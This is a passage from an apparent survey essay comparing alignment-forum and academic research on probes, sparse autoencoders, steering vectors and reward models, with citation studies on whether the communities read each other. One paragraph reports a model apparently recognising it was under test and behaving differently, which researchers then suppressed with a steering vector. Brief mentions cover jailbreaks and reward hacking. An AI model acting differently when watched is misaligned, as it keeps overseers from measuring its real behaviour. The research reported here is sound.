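*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failures to the probe finding whichever difference between the two versions is most prominent after the group averages are subtracted. Subtraction removes the most prominent difference, the words "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. The paper proposes sorting the activations into clusters first and normalising each cluster separately. This makes probes much less likely to pick up distracting features, but it does not separate what a model knows from what it expects some character to say.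 The evidence therefore supports the use of contrast pairs more than the claim that CCS finds knowledge.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

After the 2023 studies, researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ever larger language models and mostly judged them by how well they reconstructed activations and how easily people or language models could describe their features. Systematic comparisons with simpler methods came in 2025.

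Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activations.

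The researchers simulated a practitioner who trains every available probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data and only then looks at its test score. They did this because counting wins on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more variants to try. With ample, balanced data, adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score, and the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were wrong, the conditions in which the researchers had expected them to help.

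The SAE probes also performed no better than the baselines under distribution shift. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

An earlier report by Anthropic researchers had put SAE probes slightly ahead of probes on raw activations, but Kantamneni's team suspected that the baseline was weak. The Anthropic SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and the baseline used each raw activation unit's highest value, a method that works poorly on raw activations. Kantamneni's own SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used just the last token. Pooling over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but a better pooling method for the baseline lowered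 it to 8.7%. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team said they had wanted SAEs to win, but that SAEs had repeatedly looked promising only until they found a strong baseline.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes could detect that a user wanted help with something harmful. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals), and tested them on other datasets with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could not fit even the training set. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations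 was also less accurate on those prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

The DeepMind team then gave SAE research a lower priority. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, its leader, Nanda, writes that the team had spent most of 2024 on the technique, and he doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year. This is perhaps the clearest measure of lost time in any of these comparisons. The team spent the time improving scores that indicated little about usefulness, and it could have compared SAEs with linear probes much earlier. Everyone involved already knew about linear probes, so not having read the older literature is a poor explanation for the lost time.

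Sam Marks, who had used SAE features to remove gender bias from a classifier, objected that these experiments do not test the main claims for SAEs. He argued that they test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which might be false even if SAEs listed a model's concepts perfectly. He thought that a loss to linear probes should lower confidence in interpretability in general, not just in SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied the SAE had not found the right concepts.

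### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many more methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. The Stanford group includes Geiger and Potts, who had developed interchange interventions. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, taken from the published labels of those models' SAE features. The supervised methods received 144 labelled examples of each concept, which may offset any advantage this choice of concepts gave SAEs.

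The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model awards 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the user's instruction (i) and writing fluently (f), and the final score is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept gets 0, and an answer with marks of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2.

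| Method | How it works | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructs a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Trains a small addition to the model's weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
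| SAE | Uses the feature that carries the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with selection | Uses the feature that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Finds the main direction among differences between examples | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | Learns to separate the labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Ignores the model's activations | 0.914 | Not tested |

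An SAE feature chosen by its label was far behind at detection, but one chosen with labelled examples nearly caught up. The SAEs therefore often had a suitable feature under the wrong label, and Wu and colleagues accept that automatic labelling explains part of the result. Counting words did as well as the better SAE method. The detection task may therefore require little understanding of the text's meaning, but the result still makes it harder to justify the expense of training an SAE for detection.

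### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In 2025 Heap and colleagues applied the old check with random weights to SAEs. They found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produced features about as interpretable, by an automated score, as those from trained transformers. Zhang and Bowman had drawn much the same lesson from untrained networks in 2018.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead. They began with artificial activations, as the researchers at Conjecture had, but made the task harder by putting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. Earlier tests typically had about twice as many features as dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as happens in real networks, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth design, which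 allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would seem a reasonable result to anyone who didn't know the true features.

They then trained SAEs on a real language model while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on the usual tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features.

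"Close" was a loose requirement, though. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, and at that limit a direction of length 1 is 0.8 of the original plus 0.6 of a new direction at right angles to it. This left the SAEs plenty of room to learn, even though unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity near zero. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Detection from a single feature could still match the normal SAE, at 0.70, but with over 73,000 features available, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

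The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the detection score and weaker evidence against SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

All the detection tests begin with a concept that the researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that SAEs are the wrong tool for detecting known concepts but a good one for discovering which concepts matter. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so it is unsurprising that a probe on the originals detects known concepts better. But a probe cannot produce a list of candidate concepts for a researcher who does not know what to look for.

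Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two results. In one, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of texts such as news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers a headline attracted, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or directly prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

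The other result comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to the SAE to study how a model writes rhymes. After a line that ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, and the model ended that line with "rabbit". They confirmed through interventions that the model had planned the rhyme.

Errors are also easier to tolerate when an SAE is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector, because researchers can test a hypothesis in a second stage that a detector lacks. If an SAE suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can label the headlines themselves and check, without relying on the feature again.

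Nanda reached a similar view from the DeepMind experiments, and his team had found SAEs useful for spotting accidental patterns in its own data, such as prompts of one type ending in brackets. But simpler methods can sometimes make the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through an SAE feature that a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels, then found that logistic regression exposed them too. A vote among three language models differed from a quarter of the labels, and on those sentences the SAE feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. In another dataset, an SAE feature revealed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space, and logistic regression showed the same pattern.

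Marks also hoped to use interpretability to remove an unwanted concept when nobody has data that isolate it. He had done this with gender in the task of predicting people's professions from their biographies. He later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the task less impressive than it had seemed, but he still expected harder cases to need interpretability.

The evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery is therefore promising, but it comes from fewer comparisons than the evidence against using them for detection. One of the DeepMind researchers thought it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't use the model's internals.

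### Steering vectors

Steering a model by arithmetic on its internal numbers has a long history in NLP. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that taking the embedding of "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". Subramani, Suresh and Peters applied the idea inside a language model in 2022. They searched for a vector v that, when added to the hidden activations h,

h → h + αv

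made a fixed model produce a chosen sentence almost word for word. Here α sets the strength. They also subtracted such vectors from one another to turn negative reviews into positive ones, and called them steering vectors.

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023. It obtains v without a search, by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and taking the difference between the activations. Turner's team credited earlier work that had learned steering vectors and presented the less computationally demanding procedure as its contribution. Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced the same year, covers both reading and controlling a model's internal states. It finds directions with linear artificial tomography, which applies principal component analysis to the differences between many pairs of activations, much as Emmons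 did with contrast pairs. The 2023 work looks more like a reframing of known operations for safety purposes than a rediscovery.

On AxBench, none of these vectors scored close to prompting. Difference in means, which resembles activation addition but uses many examples instead of one pair, scored 0.239, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Linear artificial tomography scored lower than the SAEs. Only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues had designed themselves, scored close to fine-tuning. Steering more strongly also made every steering method worse at following the user's instruction. The tomography result is limited evidence about representation engineering as a whole, because it covers only one technique, tested on concepts taken from SAE labels.

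The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection and nearly the worst for steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept c is 1 when present and 0 when absent, n is unrelated noise, and two units compute

x₁ = c + n, x₂ = n

The best detector subtracts the second unit from the first, which leaves exactly c, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). The concept affects only the first unit, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction to the activations also lowers the second unit and disturbs whatever the network uses it for. Subtracting averages gives (1, 0) because the noise cancels out. Haufe and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in 2014. A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled finding the same pattern in language models in 2023, but those results appeared only as a figure in the representation engineering paper.

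Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite Haufe's argument as a reason to steer with the part of an SAE that rebuilds activations, not the part that detects features. They also replaced the automatic labels that had handicapped SAEs on AxBench, matching each SAE feature to the Stack Exchange tag, such as "baseball", that best fitted the posts where the feature was active. With these labels, SAE steering scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning on several Stack Exchange forums. When they tested 100 random features with the old labels, they got scores as low as Wu's.

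The two sets of results are not fully comparable. Wu's team tested each method on concepts fixed in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept up to 50 of the best-matched pairs of features and tags from each forum. Their concepts were also easier, since prompting scored higher on them too and still beat SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu's team used one steering strength for every feature, but *AxBench* describes choosing a strength for each concept, so this probably does not explain the gap. Still, the result shows that bad labels had made SAEs look much worse at steering than they are. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judging model sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to texts that matched the concept, which may have affected other methods' scores as well.

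Prompting is a hard baseline to beat for getting a model to mention baseball, because developers train models to follow instructions. It is less clearly suitable when the model has reason to treat the prompt as unreliable. Nanda describes tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations as it ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so the researchers could try again to measure its behaviour.

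## What citation and co-authorship data show

The individual cases of overlap may not be typical, since people may have written about only the ones that annoyed them. Citation and co-authorship records avoid this problem because they cover thousands of papers. Researchers have counted citations and collaborations between several pairs of groups, but apparently not between the alignment forums and the academic subfields they overlap with.

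### Two measures of separation

Homophily is the share of collaborations that stay within a group. If both authors belong to the same group in 80 of 100 co-author pairs, homophily is 80%. Whether that is high depends on the groups' sizes. If authors chose co-authors at random, homophily would be about 50% for two equally large groups, but 82% if one group contained 90% of the authors.

Citation propensity takes size into account:

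propensity = observed share of citations / share expected by chance

If NLP papers are 25% of the papers that could be cited and receive 60% of the citations that NLP papers make, NLP's propensity to cite itself is 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4. A value of 1 means that a field cites another as often as expected by chance. Because a field can receive at most 100% of the citations, the value cannot exceed 4 for a field with 25% of the papers, or 2 for a field with 50%.

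### NLP, machine learning and computer vision

*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan et al., 2026) covers 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024 in NLP, machine learning and computer vision. It links papers by six kinds of relation, such as one paper extending another's result or addressing a limitation stated in the other. From 2022 to 2024, links within each field were 2.1 to 2.7 times as common as expected by chance, and links between any two fields were less common than expected.

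These links are not citations, however. The researchers inferred many of them from the similarity of the papers' abstracts, and papers with similar abstracts are more likely to come from the same field. They therefore repeated the analysis with 138,049 real citations. The table's last column is each field's propensity multiplied by its share of the papers.

| Field | Share of papers | Propensity to link to itself (inferred links) | Propensity to cite itself (real citations) | Approximate share of real citations that stay in the field |
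|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 41% | 2.07 | 1.99 | 82% |
| Machine learning | 29% | 2.71 | 2.26 | 65% |
| Vision | 30% | 2.41 | 2.12 | 64% |

NLP has the lowest propensity even though it keeps the largest share of its citations within the field. It is the biggest field, so its maximum possible propensity is also the lowest, about 2.4 here.

Real citations crossed between fields 35 to 100% more often than the inferred links did. Vision papers cited machine learning papers slightly more often than chance would predict, with a propensity of 1.12. The propensity of machine learning papers to cite NLP papers was 0.38. NLP and vision papers rarely cited each other, with propensities of 0.06 in one direction and 0.11 in the other. Mechanistic interpretability (MI) began with image networks and shifted to language models in 2021, so its researchers moved between two fields that already rarely cited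 each other.

The study cannot show how alignment researchers cite, because it has no category for alignment. It counts alignment papers at NeurIPS as machine learning and omits those at ICML and ICLR, because NeurIPS is the only machine learning venue in the collection. The typical paper also had only four references to other papers in the collection.

An older count suggests that NLP was already isolated in 2020. In *Against Monodomainism* (2021), Saphra found 169 ICML 2020 papers that cited ACL-family conferences and 541 that cited CVPR, a single vision conference. Sixteen mentioned either of two standard language datasets, while 264 mentioned MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits. These are raw Google Scholar counts, not adjusted for how many papers each field had published, so they show that vision was more prominent than NLP at ICML but not whether ICML researchers cited NLP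 less than expected for the field's size.

Citations can also divide along lines unrelated to subject matter. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022), which Saphra co-wrote, found that American and Chinese institutions at NeurIPS cite each other's papers substantially less than those from their own region. Judging whether a low citation rate between the forums and academia is unusual therefore requires comparing it with the rates between other divided groups.

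### Reward models and evaluation metrics

The most direct evidence on an alignment topic concerns reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. NLP researchers had long built evaluation metrics, which score outputs to measure a system's quality. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and metrics do much the same job but that their developers seldom learn from one another.

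Gehrmann measured how often papers on metrics and papers on reward models cite each other, using up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, or about 10,000 citations per field and year. A cited paper counted as a metrics paper if its title or abstract contained "metric", and as a reward paper if it contained "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to their own field, compared with 15 to 20% in metrics papers. The keyword test is crude, since a paper can introduce a metric without using the word in its abstract. The figures also lack a chance baseline, so a cross-citation rate of 10% could be lower than expected or simply what the fields' sizes would predict.

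The publication record is stronger evidence of duplicated effort. By 2016, academics were training translation systems with evaluation metrics as rewards, and they later did the same for captioning and summarisation. They ran into reward hacking when systems learned to produce text that scored well but was not fluent. Research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed separately, starting with games and robotics. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, cites none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation and does not evaluate its reward model.

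Gehrmann also tested whether the developers of a reward-model benchmark had missed a useful existing tool. They had concluded that judging difficult translations required more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the same test, which asks which of two translations people preferred. For translations from English into Chinese it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. Into German it scored 68%, close to the 69% of the best language model tested. On translations into English it was clearly worse, with 59% against 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. CometKiwi thus partly solved a problem that the developers had presented as open.

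In the reverse test, Gehrmann had large language models judge whether a summary was faithful to its source article. The best one's judgments correlated at 0.50 with people's, while an older model trained for this task reached 0.59. The older model was trained on examples from the same dataset, so the gap is weaker evidence of what reward-model researchers lost by not reading about metrics.

### Interpretability

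In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found that interpretability research was well known within NLP. Outsiders could more easily have missed an obscure subject. The study covered 185,384 papers, made up of every paper at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, from 2018 to 2023, plus the papers that these cited or that cited them. A classifier sorted the added papers into conference tracks by title and abstract.

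Most citations to interpretability papers came from other tracks, but those tracks together are much larger, and Mosbach and colleagues note that interpretability did not stand out in this respect. They also measured betweenness centrality, which is higher for papers that lie on many of the shortest citation paths between other papers. Interpretability had the second-highest median of any track, behind large language models.

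Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP. Among those who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it had given them research ideas and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can do. Only nine of the 138 said it did not affect their work. Most thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but few thought progress would have been impossible. People interested in interpretability were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages may be too high.

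The study does not show whether the MI community cited this work. Its classifier sorts papers by topic, so it would tend to put MI papers and older NLP interpretability papers in the same track. A citation from one to the other would then look like any other citation within that track.

Casper's count in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* separates the communities, but it counts subjects instead of citations. It covers *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey, which Casper helped write, of methods for studying the insides of neural networks. Of the survey's 21 subsections, one was about circuits, and only four drew in significant part on work from the AI safety interpretability community. By this measure, a researcher who read only that community's work would have missed most of the field. But the proportions depend on how Casper and the other authors divided the subject,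 and they would have been quite different if circuits had been split into three subsections and some of the others merged.

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, let the citations define the groups instead. They collected 20,604 papers connected with explainable AI, the broader academic effort to make AI systems' decisions understandable, and used a program to find clusters of papers that cite one another heavily. For each pair of clusters they calculated

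p = citations between the clusters / (papers in the first × papers in the second)

With 100 papers in one cluster and 50 in the other, there are 5,000 possible citations, so 100 actual ones would give 2%.

The most isolated clusters were mostly applications, including diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images and studying soil and water. Alignment was not among them. Cunningham and Greene point to a review that found methodological flaws made every COVID-19 system it examined unfit for clinical use. They suggest that isolation can lead to such flaws, but did not test whether research in better-connected areas has fewer of them.

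Cunningham and Greene's most useful contribution to the question of rediscovery is a way to tell whether two clusters seldom cite each other because they are isolated or because they have little in common. They predicted how often each pair would cite each other, based on the similarity of their texts and of the other clusters they are linked to by citations. They call a large shortfall a knowledge gap. They found one, for example, between research on counterfactual explanations (what would have to change for a system to decide differently) and research on identifying brain tumours in scans.

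### AI safety and AI ethics

The largest studies of how separate AI safety is from other fields compare it with AI ethics, which covers issues such as bias, privacy and accountability. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They built a network of the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of the selected papers. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

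Alignment researchers and the academics whose work they overlooked would mostly fall on the same side of this divide, because the safety keywords include "mechanistic interpretability" and "reward hacking" but also "explainability" and the robustness term "out-of-distribution".

The overall figure also does not show how many people worked on both sides, though 51% of authors in the network had papers that matched keywords from both lists. Suppose there were 1,000 collaborations between safety researchers. If these made up 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, there were about 361 others. If all 361 were with ethics researchers, the 68.2% figure implies about 773 collaborations within ethics. Then 1,773 of 2,134 collaborations stay inside a field, which matches the reported 83.1%. Any collaborations with a separate mixed group would lower that percentage, so the calculation must have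 either left out the mixed authors or assigned them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the fields, but in their detailed results this figure is for authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, and has little to do with the two fields.

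Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were within five steps of each other in the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. This is the study's better evidence for a divide, but it does not show two closely connected groups, because only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They took 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the fields.

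Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest score if it never mentions the other field. A paper about a faster way to test a model for errors might have no reason to mention it. The 95.4% therefore measures how often papers don't mention the other field, and some of those omissions are harmless.

In a smaller study, two doctoral students in the social sciences mapped co-authorship within AI safety, using 200 hand-picked papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors, over 95% of whom belonged to one connected network. Universities were the most central institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers but collaborated less with others. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across these papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of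 authors who did the most to connect the others.

This suggests that safety researchers have ties to universities, but the way the papers were selected may exaggerate those ties. The students wanted papers that practitioners consider canonical, and used forum recommendations and reading lists to find them. One critic estimated that the fellowship programmes' own lists would yield 400 to 500 papers, many of which were not among the 200. Fellows may also give their university as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are. Even a researcher at a university may know little about a neighbouring academic subfield.

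### The study that is missing

None of these studies counts citations between alignment forums and academic subfields. Most rely on databases of papers, which often omit forum posts and may not count a link from a post to an academic paper as a citation. Co-authorship is an even less direct measure, because people read and use the work of many researchers they never write papers with.

A low citation rate between two fields does not prove duplication. NLP and vision researchers rarely cite each other, perhaps because they mostly study different things. Duplication can also happen when the rate is high, since a researcher can cite a neighbouring field often and still miss a crucial paper. Skalse and colleagues, for example, cited the reward-shaping theorem but not the bicycle experiment.

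A suitable study would include Alignment Forum posts, articles on company websites, preprints from the fellowships, and papers from the ACL conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It would have to treat links in posts as citations and merge versions of the same work, so that citations of a post and of the later paper count together. It could sort works by their lead authors' backgrounds, as Saphra and Wiegreffe do, instead of by venue.

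The researchers could then calculate propensities in both directions and use Cunningham and Greene's method to find topics with fewer citations than their similarity predicts. If forum posts on a topic would be expected to cite NLP papers 40 times but did so only 10 times, the researchers would know to look there. They would still have to read pairs of similar works that don't cite each other and decide whether both make the same claim. They should do this without knowing which community produced which work, since people in either one may be quick to see their own ideas in the other's.

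The same procedure should also cover a pair of academic fields, such as NLP and computer vision. If readers found just as many uncited matches there, the forums would be no worse than the rest of machine learning at citing related work.

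## Researchers' accounts of why the communities did not read each other

Citation data can show that two groups rarely cite each other, but only the people involved can explain why. The fullest account is the history by Saphra and Wiegreffe, who attribute the split in interpretability to a historical accident. Mechanistic interpretability (MI) began in computer vision, where its aims were new, and then moved into NLP, where other researchers were already pursuing similar ones. Both come from the NLP side, but they discussed the paper with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two of the best-known MI researchers.

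### From image networks to language models

In 2020, many people in machine learning regarded image classification as the core of their field. The usual way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence the output. A map might highlight a dog's ears without showing what the network computed from them. Researchers were also losing confidence in these maps. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had found that some methods produced nearly the same map after the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones.

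Olah has confirmed more than once that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the Circuits research, which traced computations through a network's weights, from saliency methods. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the Circuits approach was important and new within computer vision.

In 2021, the researchers who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models. They compared their work to reverse engineering a compiled program, which means recovering readable source code from machine code. But the contrast with saliency maps meant little in NLP, where researchers had borrowed those maps only occasionally. NLP researchers mostly studied attention patterns, trained probes and looked for neurons that respond to particular properties, and many checked their findings by intervening on the network. Mechanistic interpretability researchers arrived with much the same goals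 and methods, and they repeated some of the debates NLP researchers had already had, such as whether a correlation between an activation and a property explains anything.

Many NLP researchers did not know that the mechanistic interpretability (MI) community existed. They began to complain in public in 2023, after MI researchers had started publishing at academic conferences.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, two computer scientists in Wrocław, give much the same account in their 2025 review, *Unboxing the Black Box*. They cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so their version is not independent confirmation. They add that the clash led to a productive dialogue between the communities, but give no example.

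### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causal steps inside a network that help turn the input into the output. Their example is how a language model continues "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads find an earlier "A", and others attend to the token that followed it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head.

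Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they do not account for how the model recognises that the text is repeating or how it turns what it attends to into a prediction.

In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals is mechanistic. The narrow cultural sense covers any research by members of the MI community, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. The table applies the four senses to some typical work.

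| Example | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP researchers test a model's grammar using only inputs and outputs | No | No | No | Yes |
| NLP researchers train a probe but do not intervene on the model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| NLP researchers patch activations in GPT-2 to study gender bias | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fellow on an alignment programme trains a probe but does not intervene | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

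The two probes use the same method, but only the fellow's counts as mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense. The patching experiment does not count, even though it is the only causal study of the four. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, said in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly about the authors' social networks. A newcomer who took "mechanistic" in its technical sense could assume that research without the label had not used causal methods, and skip it.

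NLP researchers later adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" (MI), which produced its broad cultural sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to students seeking advisers in MI and funders offering grants for it. By 2026 the technical meaning had also widened on the forums, where "mech interp" could refer to almost any method for examining a model's internals. Some writers now use "ambitious" mech interp for the original goal of reverse engineering.

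### The charge of insularity

Casper made the most detailed case against the alignment community in his 2023 forum posts. He wrote that its interpretability researchers worked in a few places, were closely linked by friendships and the Alignment Forum, and concentrated on a few methods. Some of them rather dismissively called everything else "traditional interpretability". Casper thought they were repeating old work and all making similar bets, so their projects were likely to succeed or fail together.

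Casper also noted that the community usually tried to explain networks after training and seldom tried to build networks that are easier to explain. Academics had several methods for building such networks, and the two approaches combine well. Casper guessed that the gap reflected the community's small size and the interests of its first members.

Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, questioned Casper about these claims in a 2023 interview. He pointed out that one of the original papers on superposition did discuss disentanglement. He also said that the 2022 Anthropic paper in which neurons compete used the established name for such competition, lateral inhibition, so its authors did not seem to have reinvented the idea. Casper agreed that they probably knew the literature, but his complaint was that their readers might hear of this one technique and never learn about the alternatives.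 That criticism is weaker and harder to check, because a paper's reference list shows only what its authors had found.

When Filan asked which outside work deserved more attention, Casper said he did not have a very good answer. He mentioned research on adversarial inputs, his own specialty, and a lab at MIT, his own university. He had also listed 21 or 22 papers with practical results for finding or fixing faults in models, most by people outside the community, but he called the list subjective and incomplete. He said he had the same reading habits as everyone else, since nobody can keep up with all of machine learning.

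The complaints by NLP researchers are shorter, and some look weaker when read in full than when quoted. Yonatan Belinkov wrote in 2023 that a new paper on representation engineering failed to engage with about five years of relevant research. One of the paper's authors was Dan Hendrycks, who has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (MI) "misguided", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), so the paper is an odd example of the MI community's habits. Yoav Artzi described an ability of language models as "not new", and he granted that current models probably had more of it. Michael Saxon complained about people who study large language models, a much bigger group than MI researchers. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and "we" may well have included his own field. These posts are good evidence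 that well-informed people were annoyed, but they don't establish which results anyone had repeated.

Readers of Casper's posts reported similar problems in other areas. One saw the same thing in value learning, where researchers try to infer what people want from what they do, but gave no examples. Published papers on reward design mostly cite the older theorems, though forum posts may cite them less often. Another reader thought that most forum writers' knowledge of causality had stopped at an old textbook by Judea Pearl.

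Interviews suggest that concern about insularity was common. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 AI safety experts whether their community had made any big mistakes. Eight called it too insular, according to the summary of their answers in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* (2024), but they meant different things. Two wanted more contact with academia, two wanted better relations with AI ethics, two thought their colleagues undervalued other disciplines and two disliked the jargon. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the other nine did not necessarily disagree, but asking about mistakes invites criticism.

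Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the AI safety community from outside. They examined its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argued that the activities that bring people into the community also produce what its members accept as knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus society, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading research on the same forums in the evenings. If this is typical, many people form their reading habits before they do any research.

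Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities, so we can't tell from their study whether alignment researchers are more inward-looking than NLP researchers, who also have their own conferences and shared assumptions. They found members of the alignment community throughout industry, universities and policy organisations. A researcher can therefore work in a computer science department and still get most of her reading from the forums.

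### The replies

One reply is that mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers made discoveries of their own. NLP researchers had already described what individual attention heads do, but the work on induction heads explained how heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe write that this excited people in NLP. Forum readers also thought, with some reason, that Casper had overstated how closely MI resembles program synthesis and how closely deceptive alignment resembles backdoors.

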